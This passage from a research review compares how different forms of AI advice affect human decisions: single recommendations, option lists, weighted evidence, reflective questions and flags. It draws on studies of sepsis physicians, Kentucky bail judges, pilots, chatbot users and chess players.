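The most direct recent test is *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers who also worked on the intensive-care study of diuretics described earlier. In late 2025, they gave 228 US critical care physicians a set of difficult sepsis cases. For each patient, the physician chose one of 14 to 16 plans for fluids and vasopressors over the next four hours. Five experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice.

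The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without AI.

| What the physician saw | Chose a top-rated plan | Expected result of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
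| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No other differences in the second column were significant, including those between each kind of advice and no AI. The result still counts against the idea that less prescriptive advice is safer, because the AI was usually wrong in these cases and the single recommendation didn't make decisions worse.

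Physicians with AI chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians without it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. But they also adapted poor recommendations. When the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors, compared with 21.3% when the advice was good. Among plans that differed from a poor recommendation, those one step away were far more likely to be top-rated than those further away.

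The lists prompted less of this kind of adjustment. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of the listed plans in 38.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% without AI, and followed good and poor lists to a similar extent. Misleading lists of options to avoid reduced the share choosing a listed plan from 15.5% to 4.1%, which means they steered some physicians away from good treatments. One physician complained of getting "opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 would have preferred advice on what to do rather than what to avoid.

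These lists were much narrower than the set of options for the patient with the possible infection. The AI scored 12 fixed plans, so it could not suggest the option that would have produced information, which was to give a little fluid and add a vasopressor only if that failed. Physicians could still choose such a plan themselves. The study is therefore good evidence against listing a few top-scoring treatments, but weaker evidence against presenting acting, waiting and testing with the drawbacks of each.

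Lists can also increase over-reliance in diagnosis. In the radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases when the model listed possible diagnoses, but followed a wrong diagnosis in only 25% to 31% when it gave its standard answer. A list may look more thorough than a single answer, even when the same model produced both. However, the model may have made its mistakes on different cases in the two formats, and a list of diagnoses doesn't describe the downsides of acting on each one.

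### Kentucky judges who already knew the risk

The experiments above used simulations or written cases. The best evidence from real decisions on adding a recommendation to a risk estimate comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. A checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial. An official told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge decided within minutes whether to require money bail.

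In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change the checklist. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". If a recommendation only conveyed information about risk, this one should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level.

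The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, while the share for high-risk defendants hardly changed. Part of the rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been considering the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this change, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by about 5 to 6 percentage points, or 30–40%, for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

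As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge would hardly need a label to see that they were low-risk. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

Blame is a plausible explanation. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. After the law changed, a judge who released someone could put part of the blame on the legislature. Such blame is close to the personal cost of overruling in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

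Judicial elections provide some support for this explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. The judges' exposure to blame changed with the election calendar, which is unlikely to have affected the defendants' actual risk.

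The Kentucky recommendation came from a state law, so judges may have taken it more seriously than they would a suggestion from a program. They also had to give a reason to depart from it, which takes a little effort. Even so, they required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. According to a policy brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright, because a defendant who could have paid bail is released either way. Judges could therefore require money bail less often without jailing many fewer people.

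The findings show that a recommendation can change real decisions even when people already have the risk estimate, but they don't show that it made those decisions better. Wrong recommendations can also change decisions. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which found that when officials made arithmetic mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines, the mistaken recommendations affected judges' sentences.

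### What explains the different results

Much depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a recommendation produces 10 more correct decisions per 100 than a description when the advice is right, and 20 fewer when it is wrong. With g for the gain and l for the loss, the recommendation is better overall if the share of advice that is right exceeds

l / (g + l)

Here that is 20/30, or about 67%. If the advice is right 75% of the time, as in the trauma experiment, then over 1,000 decisions the recommendation gains 75 correct decisions and loses 50. If it is right 60% of the time, it gains 60 and loses 80. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If some are worse than others, a designer should measure g and l in points of benefit and harm.

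The Delft experiment shows that l can be large, but it wasn't designed to measure how often the advice would be right in practice. Both g and l also depend on who is deciding. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews 13 studies that separated right from wrong advice. Wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, but experts and more confident people were less likely to follow it.

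The sepsis result is harder to explain this way, because the recommendation was usually wrong and still did no detectable harm. One difference is that the physicians could follow part of it, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressors. A participant on the crisis line had to choose between the police and medical help, and a helicopter pilot had to pass the weather on one side or the other. A wrong recommendation is probably less dangerous when people can correct part of it.

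Whether people form their own view before seeing the advice also matters. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), trainee teachers who made their own judgement first copied a misleading recommendation in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who didn't. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well. This could help explain why wrong recommendations did so little harm in the trauma experiment, where most clinicians had answered before they saw a recommendation. The helicopter pilots, by contrast, could call up a suggested route before working out their own.

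Time pressure seems to keep people closer to the view they start with, whether it is the AI's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with non-experts that appear to conflict. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from it when it was wrong. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, participants answered first, and those with more time were more willing to change their answer to match the AI's.

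An early recommendation therefore has the most influence on people in a hurry, whether it is right or wrong. It can also save time. In a third experiment described by Mastrianni and colleagues, Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation before deciding rather than afterwards. This supports giving an instruction immediately in an emergency, if the danger signal is reliable enough. When there is time for the person to decide first, showing the recommendation afterwards gives more protection against the AI's mistakes.

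When a patient's condition is changing, an early recommendation is also based on less information. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a display could show how likely a missing result, such as a brain scan, is to change the recommendation, how long the result would take to get, and how the patient might change in the meantime. A trauma team could then compare acting now with getting more information. The displays that Mastrianni and colleagues tested didn't include these details.

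## Testing advice that offers evidence or questions instead of an answer

Miller proposed that an AI adviser should give evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation, but nobody had tested the idea at the time. Since 2024, several experiments have compared such advisers with ones that recommend an option, and others have tested advisers that comment on the user's reasoning or only ask questions. Withholding the answer has sometimes reduced over-reliance, but it has seldom improved decisions overall, and people often take longer to decide.

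### House prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had 302 people judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house, such as its age and location. A model weighed each fact as evidence for or against a price range:

Weight of evidence = log [P(fact, if the house is in this range) / P(fact, if it is in another range)]

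Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 20% of other houses. A fireplace then has a weight of log 3 (about 1.1) in favour of a high price. A fact that is more common among the other houses has a negative weight and counts against a high price.

One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another group saw the same evidence but was not told the prediction or which price range the evidence referred to. The third group saw the evidence about all three price ranges and no prediction.

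| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability people gave their answer and the truth, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Evidence on every price range produced the best (lowest) score and much less over-reliance than a prediction, with no clear difference in time. But the improvement in the score was small, and every group's average was worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by always giving their chosen answer a 50% chance.

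Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow the model less. People who saw all the evidence rejected 6.6 percentage points more of the correct predictions than people who saw the prediction, and accepted 20.6 points fewer of the wrong ones. By the formula used earlier to compare recommendations with descriptions, showing the prediction would produce more correct answers than showing all the evidence if the model were right more than about 76% of the time. The break-even point is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction can still pick the other wrong price.

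Evidence can also mislead people by itself. In a separate experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Everybody who saw that evidence chose medium, but the right answer was high. The evidence came from the same model as the prediction, so hiding the prediction did not hide the model's mistake. When the price ranges are equally common, as they were in this model's data, the model predicts the range with the highest total weight of evidence, so a careful reader could work out the hidden prediction by adding up the evidence.

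### Whether people open the evidence

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got less encouraging results. 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each stranger, including age, education and whether the job was part-time, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. One group had no AI, while the other groups saw either the model's estimate, the evidence for and against a high income, both together, or two buttons that revealed the evidence. The buttons came closest to Miller's proposal, in which people decide what to look into.

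| What people saw | Brier score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| The model's estimate | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| The estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the buttons may not have made people less accurate, but there was no sign that they helped. All three groups with access to the evidence took significantly longer than the people who had no AI or only the model's estimate. Kornowicz did not measure over-reliance.

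Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 opened both sides of the evidence for every stranger. The other 34 skipped at least some of it, even though they had only four decisions to make and money at stake. Evidence didn't seem to make people think harder about the strangers, either. When they explained their estimates afterwards, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts, while the AI groups averaged between 1.6 and 2.0.

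The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, and their model was wrong half the time. Kornowicz's model would have been correct for 15 of the 20 strangers in the pool, so people had less to gain by resisting its advice.

### How much evidence people need before saying yes

Two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026) tested for this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, one had only a recommendation, and one could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The other two had a recommendation plus either an explanation or a way to explore other interpretations.

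Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. The groups also differed in how much evidence they needed before accepting that a theme was present. Benk and Miller calculated this from the share of real themes that people accepted (the hit rate) and the share of false themes that they accepted (the false-alarm rate):

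Evidence threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Someone with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a threshold of 0.64. Every design with a recommendation lowered the threshold, by between 0.19 and 0.34, while evidence alone had no clear effect. If this person's threshold fell by 0.34 and their ability to tell real themes from false ones stayed the same, they would accept 63% of real themes and 17% of false ones.

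Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". Whether it does harm depends on how serious each of the two errors is, as with an action threshold. Participants were cautious to begin with, so accepting themes more readily may have corrected some of their mistakes. In Benk and Miller's example of an analyst who identifies criminal suspects, the same shift could lead to more accusations against innocent people.

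### Adding explanations and probabilities to an answer

Another approach is to give the answer along with something that helps people judge it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this on students, 20 in each condition, using an AI that was right on six of every ten problems. One set of problems was visual puzzles with a picture missing from a pattern, and the other came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

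On the visual puzzles, unaided students got 24.6% right, and those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Showing students an explanation, a heatmap of the picture or the probability of each possible answer, in addition to the AI's answer, made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a language model's explanation. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

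The law questions gave a very different result.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

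The language model's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than anything else, and students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This may be because students could spot a faulty argument in words more easily than a faulty description of shapes. The probabilities were less useful here because the model often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. But each student answered the same ten questions, so the 47.5% depends on explanations of only four wrong answers. If two of those explanations happened to be poorly argued, this type of advice would look unusually helpful.

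Explanations helped less in diagnosing skin disease. Orson Xu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), the clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction. Explanations from language models made people more confident even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague ones more convincing.

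These skin-disease results do not show how Miller's approach would perform in that field. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes EvaSkan, a tool that shows users the evidence for and against a possible skin cancer diagnosis they select. Nobody had published a test of EvaSkan with users when Kornowicz reviewed the field in late 2024.

### Commenting on an investor's own plan

An adviser can also start from what the person already thinks. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, built two assistants with GPT-4o and had 21 people use both to adjust an imaginary investment portfolio. RecommendAI named funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted comments into their text. When one person planned to buy one of two biotechnology funds, ExtendAI asked why they didn't diversify, since the funds had different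 focuses.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Increase in the number of countries invested in | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 18 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 | 10 |

People using ExtendAI spent nearly half their time writing. Portfolios became slightly more balanced across countries with ExtendAI and across industries with RecommendAI. Both differences were small compared with the variation between people, and Reicherts and colleagues did not test any of the differences for statistical significance. Accuracy and over-reliance cannot be calculated for this task because there is no single right portfolio.

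The drop from 18 confident people to 9 satisfied ones suggests that RecommendAI made some investors overconfident. But satisfaction also depended on fund prices the researchers had made up, so a sensible choice could still lose money.

The interviews showed that people who were still deciding found ExtendAI's comments useful, but those with a finished plan tended to ignore its criticism. One said, "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy." An adviser that builds on someone's reasoning may therefore need to comment before that person decides. It may also miss good options that the person never considered, and several people valued RecommendAI for suggesting such options.

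### Pilots choosing where to land

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to choose another airport after an engine failure, after a passenger's heart attack and after the destination airport closed. All of them had a table that compared the weather, runways and remaining fuel at nearby airports. The pilots were split into four groups of eight, and the first group had only the table. The second group also got up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. The third got no recommendations, but the software highlighted possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. The fourth saw the highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

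Nearly all the pilots chose the same airport after the engine failure, and nearly all agreed after the heart attack too, so only the airport closure could reveal over-reliance. Hamburg had closed, and the software favoured Hanover without accounting for the other Hamburg-bound flights that would also divert there and fill it up.

| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
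|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. The highlights may have misled pilots too. Berlin was a good alternative, but the software marked its slightly wet runway in red. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore, although they considered the runway safe. Colour can therefore influence people's choices even when the software makes no recommendation.

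After the engine failure, pilots with any kind of AI support decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster than those with only the table, and those with recommendations were no faster than those with highlights. After the heart attack, pilots with both recommendations and highlights were 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations, although this evidence is weaker. Many of them had already picked Casablanca during normal flight in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. An emergency may leave no time to compare options, but people can sometimes compare them beforehand, much as a traffic alert prepares a crew for a resolution advisory. When the airport closed, nobody was in a hurry, and pilots took about as long with each version.

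### A chatbot that only asks questions

The largest of these trials comes from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports on 3,793 adults in the UK and US, who answered questions designed to expose common errors of judgement. One group had no AI, and another could choose whether to open a chatbot. A third had to message the chatbot at least once before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but BIT had told their chatbot to ask questions that encourage reflection instead of giving answers. All the chatbots used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

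Each test had two versions, and BIT measured how far people's choices differed between them:

- In the sunk-cost test, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. They had already paid either the full $300 or a $30 deposit, and neither was refundable.
- In the outcome-bias test, a taxi driver took the route that was less often late, and the passenger either caught or missed a flight. People then chose a route for the next trip.
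- In the decoy test, people chose between a cheap and an expensive magazine subscription, with or without an inferior option at the same price as the expensive one.

The table gives the gap between the two versions of each test in percentage points. A smaller gap means a smaller bias.

| Test | No AI | Chatbot that gave answers | Chatbot that only asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 16 | 24 |
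| Outcome bias | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy | 10 | 30 | 17 |

The chatbot that gave answers changed all three gaps significantly, while the one that only asked questions changed none significantly. Answers helped with the taxi because the chatbot could point out that a route with an 11% chance of being late is better than one with a 15% chance, whatever happened last time. BIT's example questions for the reflective chatbot included "What does your own experience tell you about this?", which could even draw attention to the missed flight.

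The gap between the two groups probably exaggerates the sunk-cost bias, because people who had paid only the deposit still owed $270 if they kept the hotel room, while those who had paid in full owed nothing. Someone who liked the hotel slightly better would have a good reason to keep it only if they had already paid in full.

The decoy result shows how an answer can make things worse, because the chatbot's advice depended even more on the list of options than people's unaided choices did. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive subscription, then recommend that subscription anyway because it was clearly better than the decoy. Without the decoy, the chatbot sometimes treated the high price as a trick and steered people to the cheap option.

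Questions did have an effect in a moral test. Far more people approve of diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five than of pushing someone in front of it to save the five. Among those who considered the diversion first, the reflective chatbot significantly reduced this gap. BIT suggests that it led people to notice what the cases have in common. Their answers became more consistent, but not necessarily better, since many philosophers think the two acts really do differ morally.

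### How drop-out distorts the comparison

In BIT's trial, 94% of participants without AI finished, compared with 83% of those with the optional chatbot, 70% of those with the compulsory chatbot that gave answers and 65% of those with the compulsory reflective chatbot. Waiting for the chatbot's replies took time, and the typical session lasted almost ten minutes with either compulsory chatbot, compared with six minutes without AI. Among other differences, people who finished were younger than those who left and more likely to have an above-average income.

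Uneven drop-out can create an apparent benefit even if a chatbot changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30 of every 100 people answer hastily and always commit the sunk cost fallacy, while the other 70 never do. The gap is 30 points if everyone finishes, but zero among those who remain if the hasty people leave because they don't want to chat.

BIT calculated a worst case in which the people who dropped out would have given the most extreme answers. Some of the effects could then shrink substantially or even reverse. That case is unlikely, but drop-out still makes the fall from 29 to 16 points weaker evidence than a trial of this size would normally provide. The two compulsory chatbots are easier to compare with each other, because their completion rates differed by only five points and their sessions took equally long. The chatbot that gave answers did significantly better on outcome bias than the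 reflective one.

### What the experiments leave out

In most of these studies, people judged facts, such as whether a house was expensive or a stranger was well paid. The studies that gave people evidence for and against each answer left out the downsides of acting on that answer, as did the system for sorting job advertisements described earlier.

None of the studies offered waiting or finding out more as an option with its drawbacks stated. The study of pilots came closest, because they could ask air traffic control about Hanover, and those who did learned that it was running out of room. But the software didn't list "Ask how busy Hanover is" beside the airports, with the time and fuel that asking would take, so the study can't show whether listing a useful question would have prevented the mistake.

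Several of the samples were too small to distinguish between designs. If recommendations mislead 75% of pilots and highlights mislead 50%, a study would need about 58 pilots per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Zhang and colleagues had eight. Larger samples usually came from online panels, whose members were paid a few pounds to judge unfamiliar things. People facing the rare, serious decisions that Miller had in mind presumably have more reason to read the evidence than Kornowicz's participants did.

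Measuring only the accuracy of final decisions can hide a change in which mistakes people make, as it did in Benk and Miller's experiment, and it leaves out the time people spend deciding. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the use of AI advice, found that final accuracy was a common measure, used in 16 studies. Only about five looked separately at cases where people had initially disagreed with the AI.

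A more direct test of option-based advice could use the display for the patient with a possible infection. Researchers could randomly assign physicians to see all four options or only the best one, and vary how often the program's estimates are wrong. They could then score each decision in points of benefit and harm, and subtract any points the patient loses while the physician reads.

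## Checking what advice does to later decisions and to people's own search for information

Advice can change how much people find out before deciding and how well they make the next decision on their own. A trial that scored only the physician's choice from the display could miss both effects. Either can do harm even when the advice is correct.

### How accurate advice can stop a useful inquiry

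A physician often sees a risk score before deciding whether to read old records or order tests. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, modelled this sequence mathematically. In their model, a person starts with a probability for each possible state of affairs and revises these probabilities after receiving advice. The person then chooses how thoroughly to investigate, which uses resources, before acting.

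Chen and colleagues score the outcome by its gross value, which is how good the final action is on average, and by its net value, which is the gross value minus the effort of investigating. The person in the model aims for the highest net value. A patient cares mostly about the gross value, because the physician does the investigating.

Their treatment example has three kinds of patient. Treatment gains 1 point for the 30% who have a mild illness, loses 3 points for the 60% who have a condition it worsens, and gains 3 points for the 10% who are severely ill. Leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Treating everyone would lose an average of 1.2 points per patient, so the physician has to learn more before treating anyone.

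Suppose an AI system tells the physician, with perfect accuracy, whether each patient is severely ill. The physician treats the severely ill patients. Each of the others has a one-in-three chance of the mild illness and a two-in-three chance of the condition that treatment worsens. The physician neither investigates these patients further nor treats them. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients. The numbers treated are calculated from the model's formulas.

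| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients treated (of 100) | 86 | 100 |
| Mildly ill patients treated (of 300) | 133 | 0 |
| Patients made worse by treatment (of 600) | 9 | 0 |
| Gross value | 364 | 300 |
| Cost of investigating | 244 | 0 |
| Net value | 120 | 300 |

The advice lowers the gross value by 17.6%. Without it, investigating is worthwhile because it may find severely ill patients, and it also finds many of the mildly ill. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, information about the remaining patients is worth too little to justify investigating them.

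Whether this counts as harm depends on what physicians do with the effort they save. If they spend it on other patients, the advice is a large improvement. Otherwise, 133 people miss a treatment that would have helped them, and few hospitals would notice, because the severe cases look better than before. Under the cost measure in this example, advice never lowers the net value. Chen and colleagues give another example, with a different cost measure, in which both values fall.

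The same advice would produce better decisions if it came later. If the physicians investigated as before and only then learned who was severely ill, the gross value would be 407, but the net value would be only 164. Physicians who know the advice is coming may also investigate less.

Improving advice can make decisions worse until the advice is good enough. In the example, giving the advice for a random half of the patients lowers the gross value from 364 to 332, and giving it for all patients lowers the value to 300. A system that identified all three kinds of patient perfectly would raise the value to 600. Chen and colleagues show that making advice easier to interpret can also lower the gross value, because people then use more of the advice and investigate less.

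Advice can also change what a person looks into without stopping their search. In another of their examples, a correct classification is worth 30 points for each of three serious categories and 5 for a routine one. Advice that makes the routine category more likely shifts some of the person's attention to it, which makes them worse at telling the serious categories apart. The gross value falls by 0.6%, so this effect may be too small to matter in many settings.

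### Why the number of possible states matters

In this model, advice can't lower the gross value if there are only two possible states, such as infection and no infection. The best plan is to investigate until the probability of infection reaches a lower or an upper stopping point, and advice doesn't change either one. Suppose the stopping points are 10% and 60%, and treatment has the usual 20 points of benefit and 5 of harm. A patient who starts at 25% has a 30% chance of reaching 60%, where treatment is worth 10 points, so the gross value is 3 points.

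If advice moves the probability to 15% for half of such patients and to 35% for the other half, the physician keeps investigating until reaching the same stopping points. On average, 30% of the patients still end up at 60%, so the gross value stays at 3. If the advice instead moves the probability to 65% for a third of them and to 5% for the rest, the physician stops at once, already more certain than the investigation would have made them, and the gross value rises to 3.75.

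With three possible states, advice can settle one question and lead a person to stop investigating before they answer another. In the treatment example, the AI rules out severe illness, and the physician never finds out which of the other two conditions the patient has.

The guarantee for two states assumes that people can investigate as little or as much as they like, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty they remove. Real tests come in fixed sizes. In the infection example with an instant test, testing a patient at 25% has a gross value of 3.75 points. Suppose advice moves about a third of such patients to 60% and the rest to 7%. Both figures are just outside the testing range, so the physician treats the first group and leaves the second untreated, without testing either. The gross value falls to 3.40, although the net value rises from 3.25 to 3.40. With an ordinary blood test,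 then, advice can lower the gross value even when a question has only two possible answers.

The model also assumes that people know exactly how accurate the advice is and choose the best investigation for their purposes. The harm can therefore occur without over-reliance or laziness, though either could add to it. Chen and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples. Small changes to those numbers don't remove the harm, but it would take data to find out how often real decisions resemble the examples.

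There is some evidence that people do investigate less. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy there let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people, who could see its prediction. But showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of letting the AI decide the confident cases.

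Advice may also end an inquiry by making people feel ready to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. Payment for accuracy made them more willing to withhold judgement, but still less willing than people without advice.

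### Showing chess players a move or only a warning

Chess is well suited to studying later decisions because a game is a long series of them and a computer can score each move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, and describe the results in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* In some games, an AI tool showed the best move at certain critical moments (a recommendation). In others, it only flagged those moments as important (descriptive advice). In the rest, it gave no help.

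Showing players the move helped them more at that moment than showing only a flag. But those players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Players who saw only a flag slowed down to think, found better moves than they would have without help, and played better afterwards. Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after a revealed move the "uncharted waters" effect, and attribute it to players losing their train of thought and making less effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

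Both kinds of help were better than none, so the benefit of seeing the move outweighed the later decline. Expert players got more than 70% of the revealed move's benefit from the flag alone. Weaker players got less from the flag, presumably because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help much if they can't find it.

Whether a recommendation or a flag is better depends on how many unaided decisions follow. To take invented numbers, suppose a recommendation gains 10 points at once and loses 1 point on each later decision, while a flag gains 6 points at once and half a point on each later decision. The recommendation is ahead after two later decisions, by 8 points to 7, and the flag is ahead after three, by 7.5 to 7. The article doesn't report how large the decline was or how long it lasted, but the comparison suggests that a recommendation does less harm when no unaided decisions follow.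 Poulidis and colleagues also think that an explicit instruction is right when a pilot has to avoid a collision.

A flag in chess is unusually informative because it comes from a program that is almost never wrong, so a player who sees one knows that a careful search is likely to be worthwhile. A sepsis alert that is right 12% of the time gives a physician much less reason to search, so flags may work less well in a hospital than they did in chess.

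### Letting students ask for the answer

In a second experiment, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed more than 200 chess-club students through 12 weeks of training. All the students got automatic alerts at critical positions, but the alerts did not show the best move. A randomly chosen half also had a button that revealed it.

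Students with only the alerts improved by 64%, while those who also had the button improved by 30%. The gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended. Students used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they pressed it every three to four moves. Strong players overused it too. Many knew it was bad for their learning, and one said it "won't win me games against humans later on".

Students with the button also completed fewer training games, according to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's web page. Some of the gap may therefore come from less practice, not only from less thinking during each game. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the alerts helped anyone learn. It does count against combining options with a recommendation that people can request whenever they want. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait, for example 30 seconds,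 or limiting how often they can ask. Either would be reasonable in training, but a physician whose patient is deteriorating shouldn't have to wait for a recommendation.

### Recommending an option the person can follow up

Stockfish, a leading chess program, picks the move that is strongest if the player continues perfectly. That move may lead to a position in which an ordinary player soon makes a mistake, so a different move may be better for that player.

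In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) looked for chess moves that players could follow up. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict what players of a given rating would do next and how their games would end. The system picked the move with the best expected result for a player of that rating. In simulations that changed a single move, its choices did over 2% better than Stockfish's for weak players (rated 800) and about 0.3% better for very strong ones (rated 2400).

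They then tested the system with 20 players in 600 games. In each game, the participant took over just after the system, Stockfish or a simulated human player had chosen a move. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the system's moves than after Stockfish's, with a gap of more than 35% at the lowest level. Players rated above 2000 did about equally well after both. The researchers chose positions in which they expected a gap of at least 20%, so the gain in an ordinary game would be much smaller, as it was in the simulations.

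The participants in this study had no choice about following the advice, because the move had already been played. Reduced effort after accepting a recommendation therefore can't explain why weaker players struggled after Stockfish's moves. The positions must have been harder for them to play, and this difficulty may also explain part of the "uncharted waters" effect.

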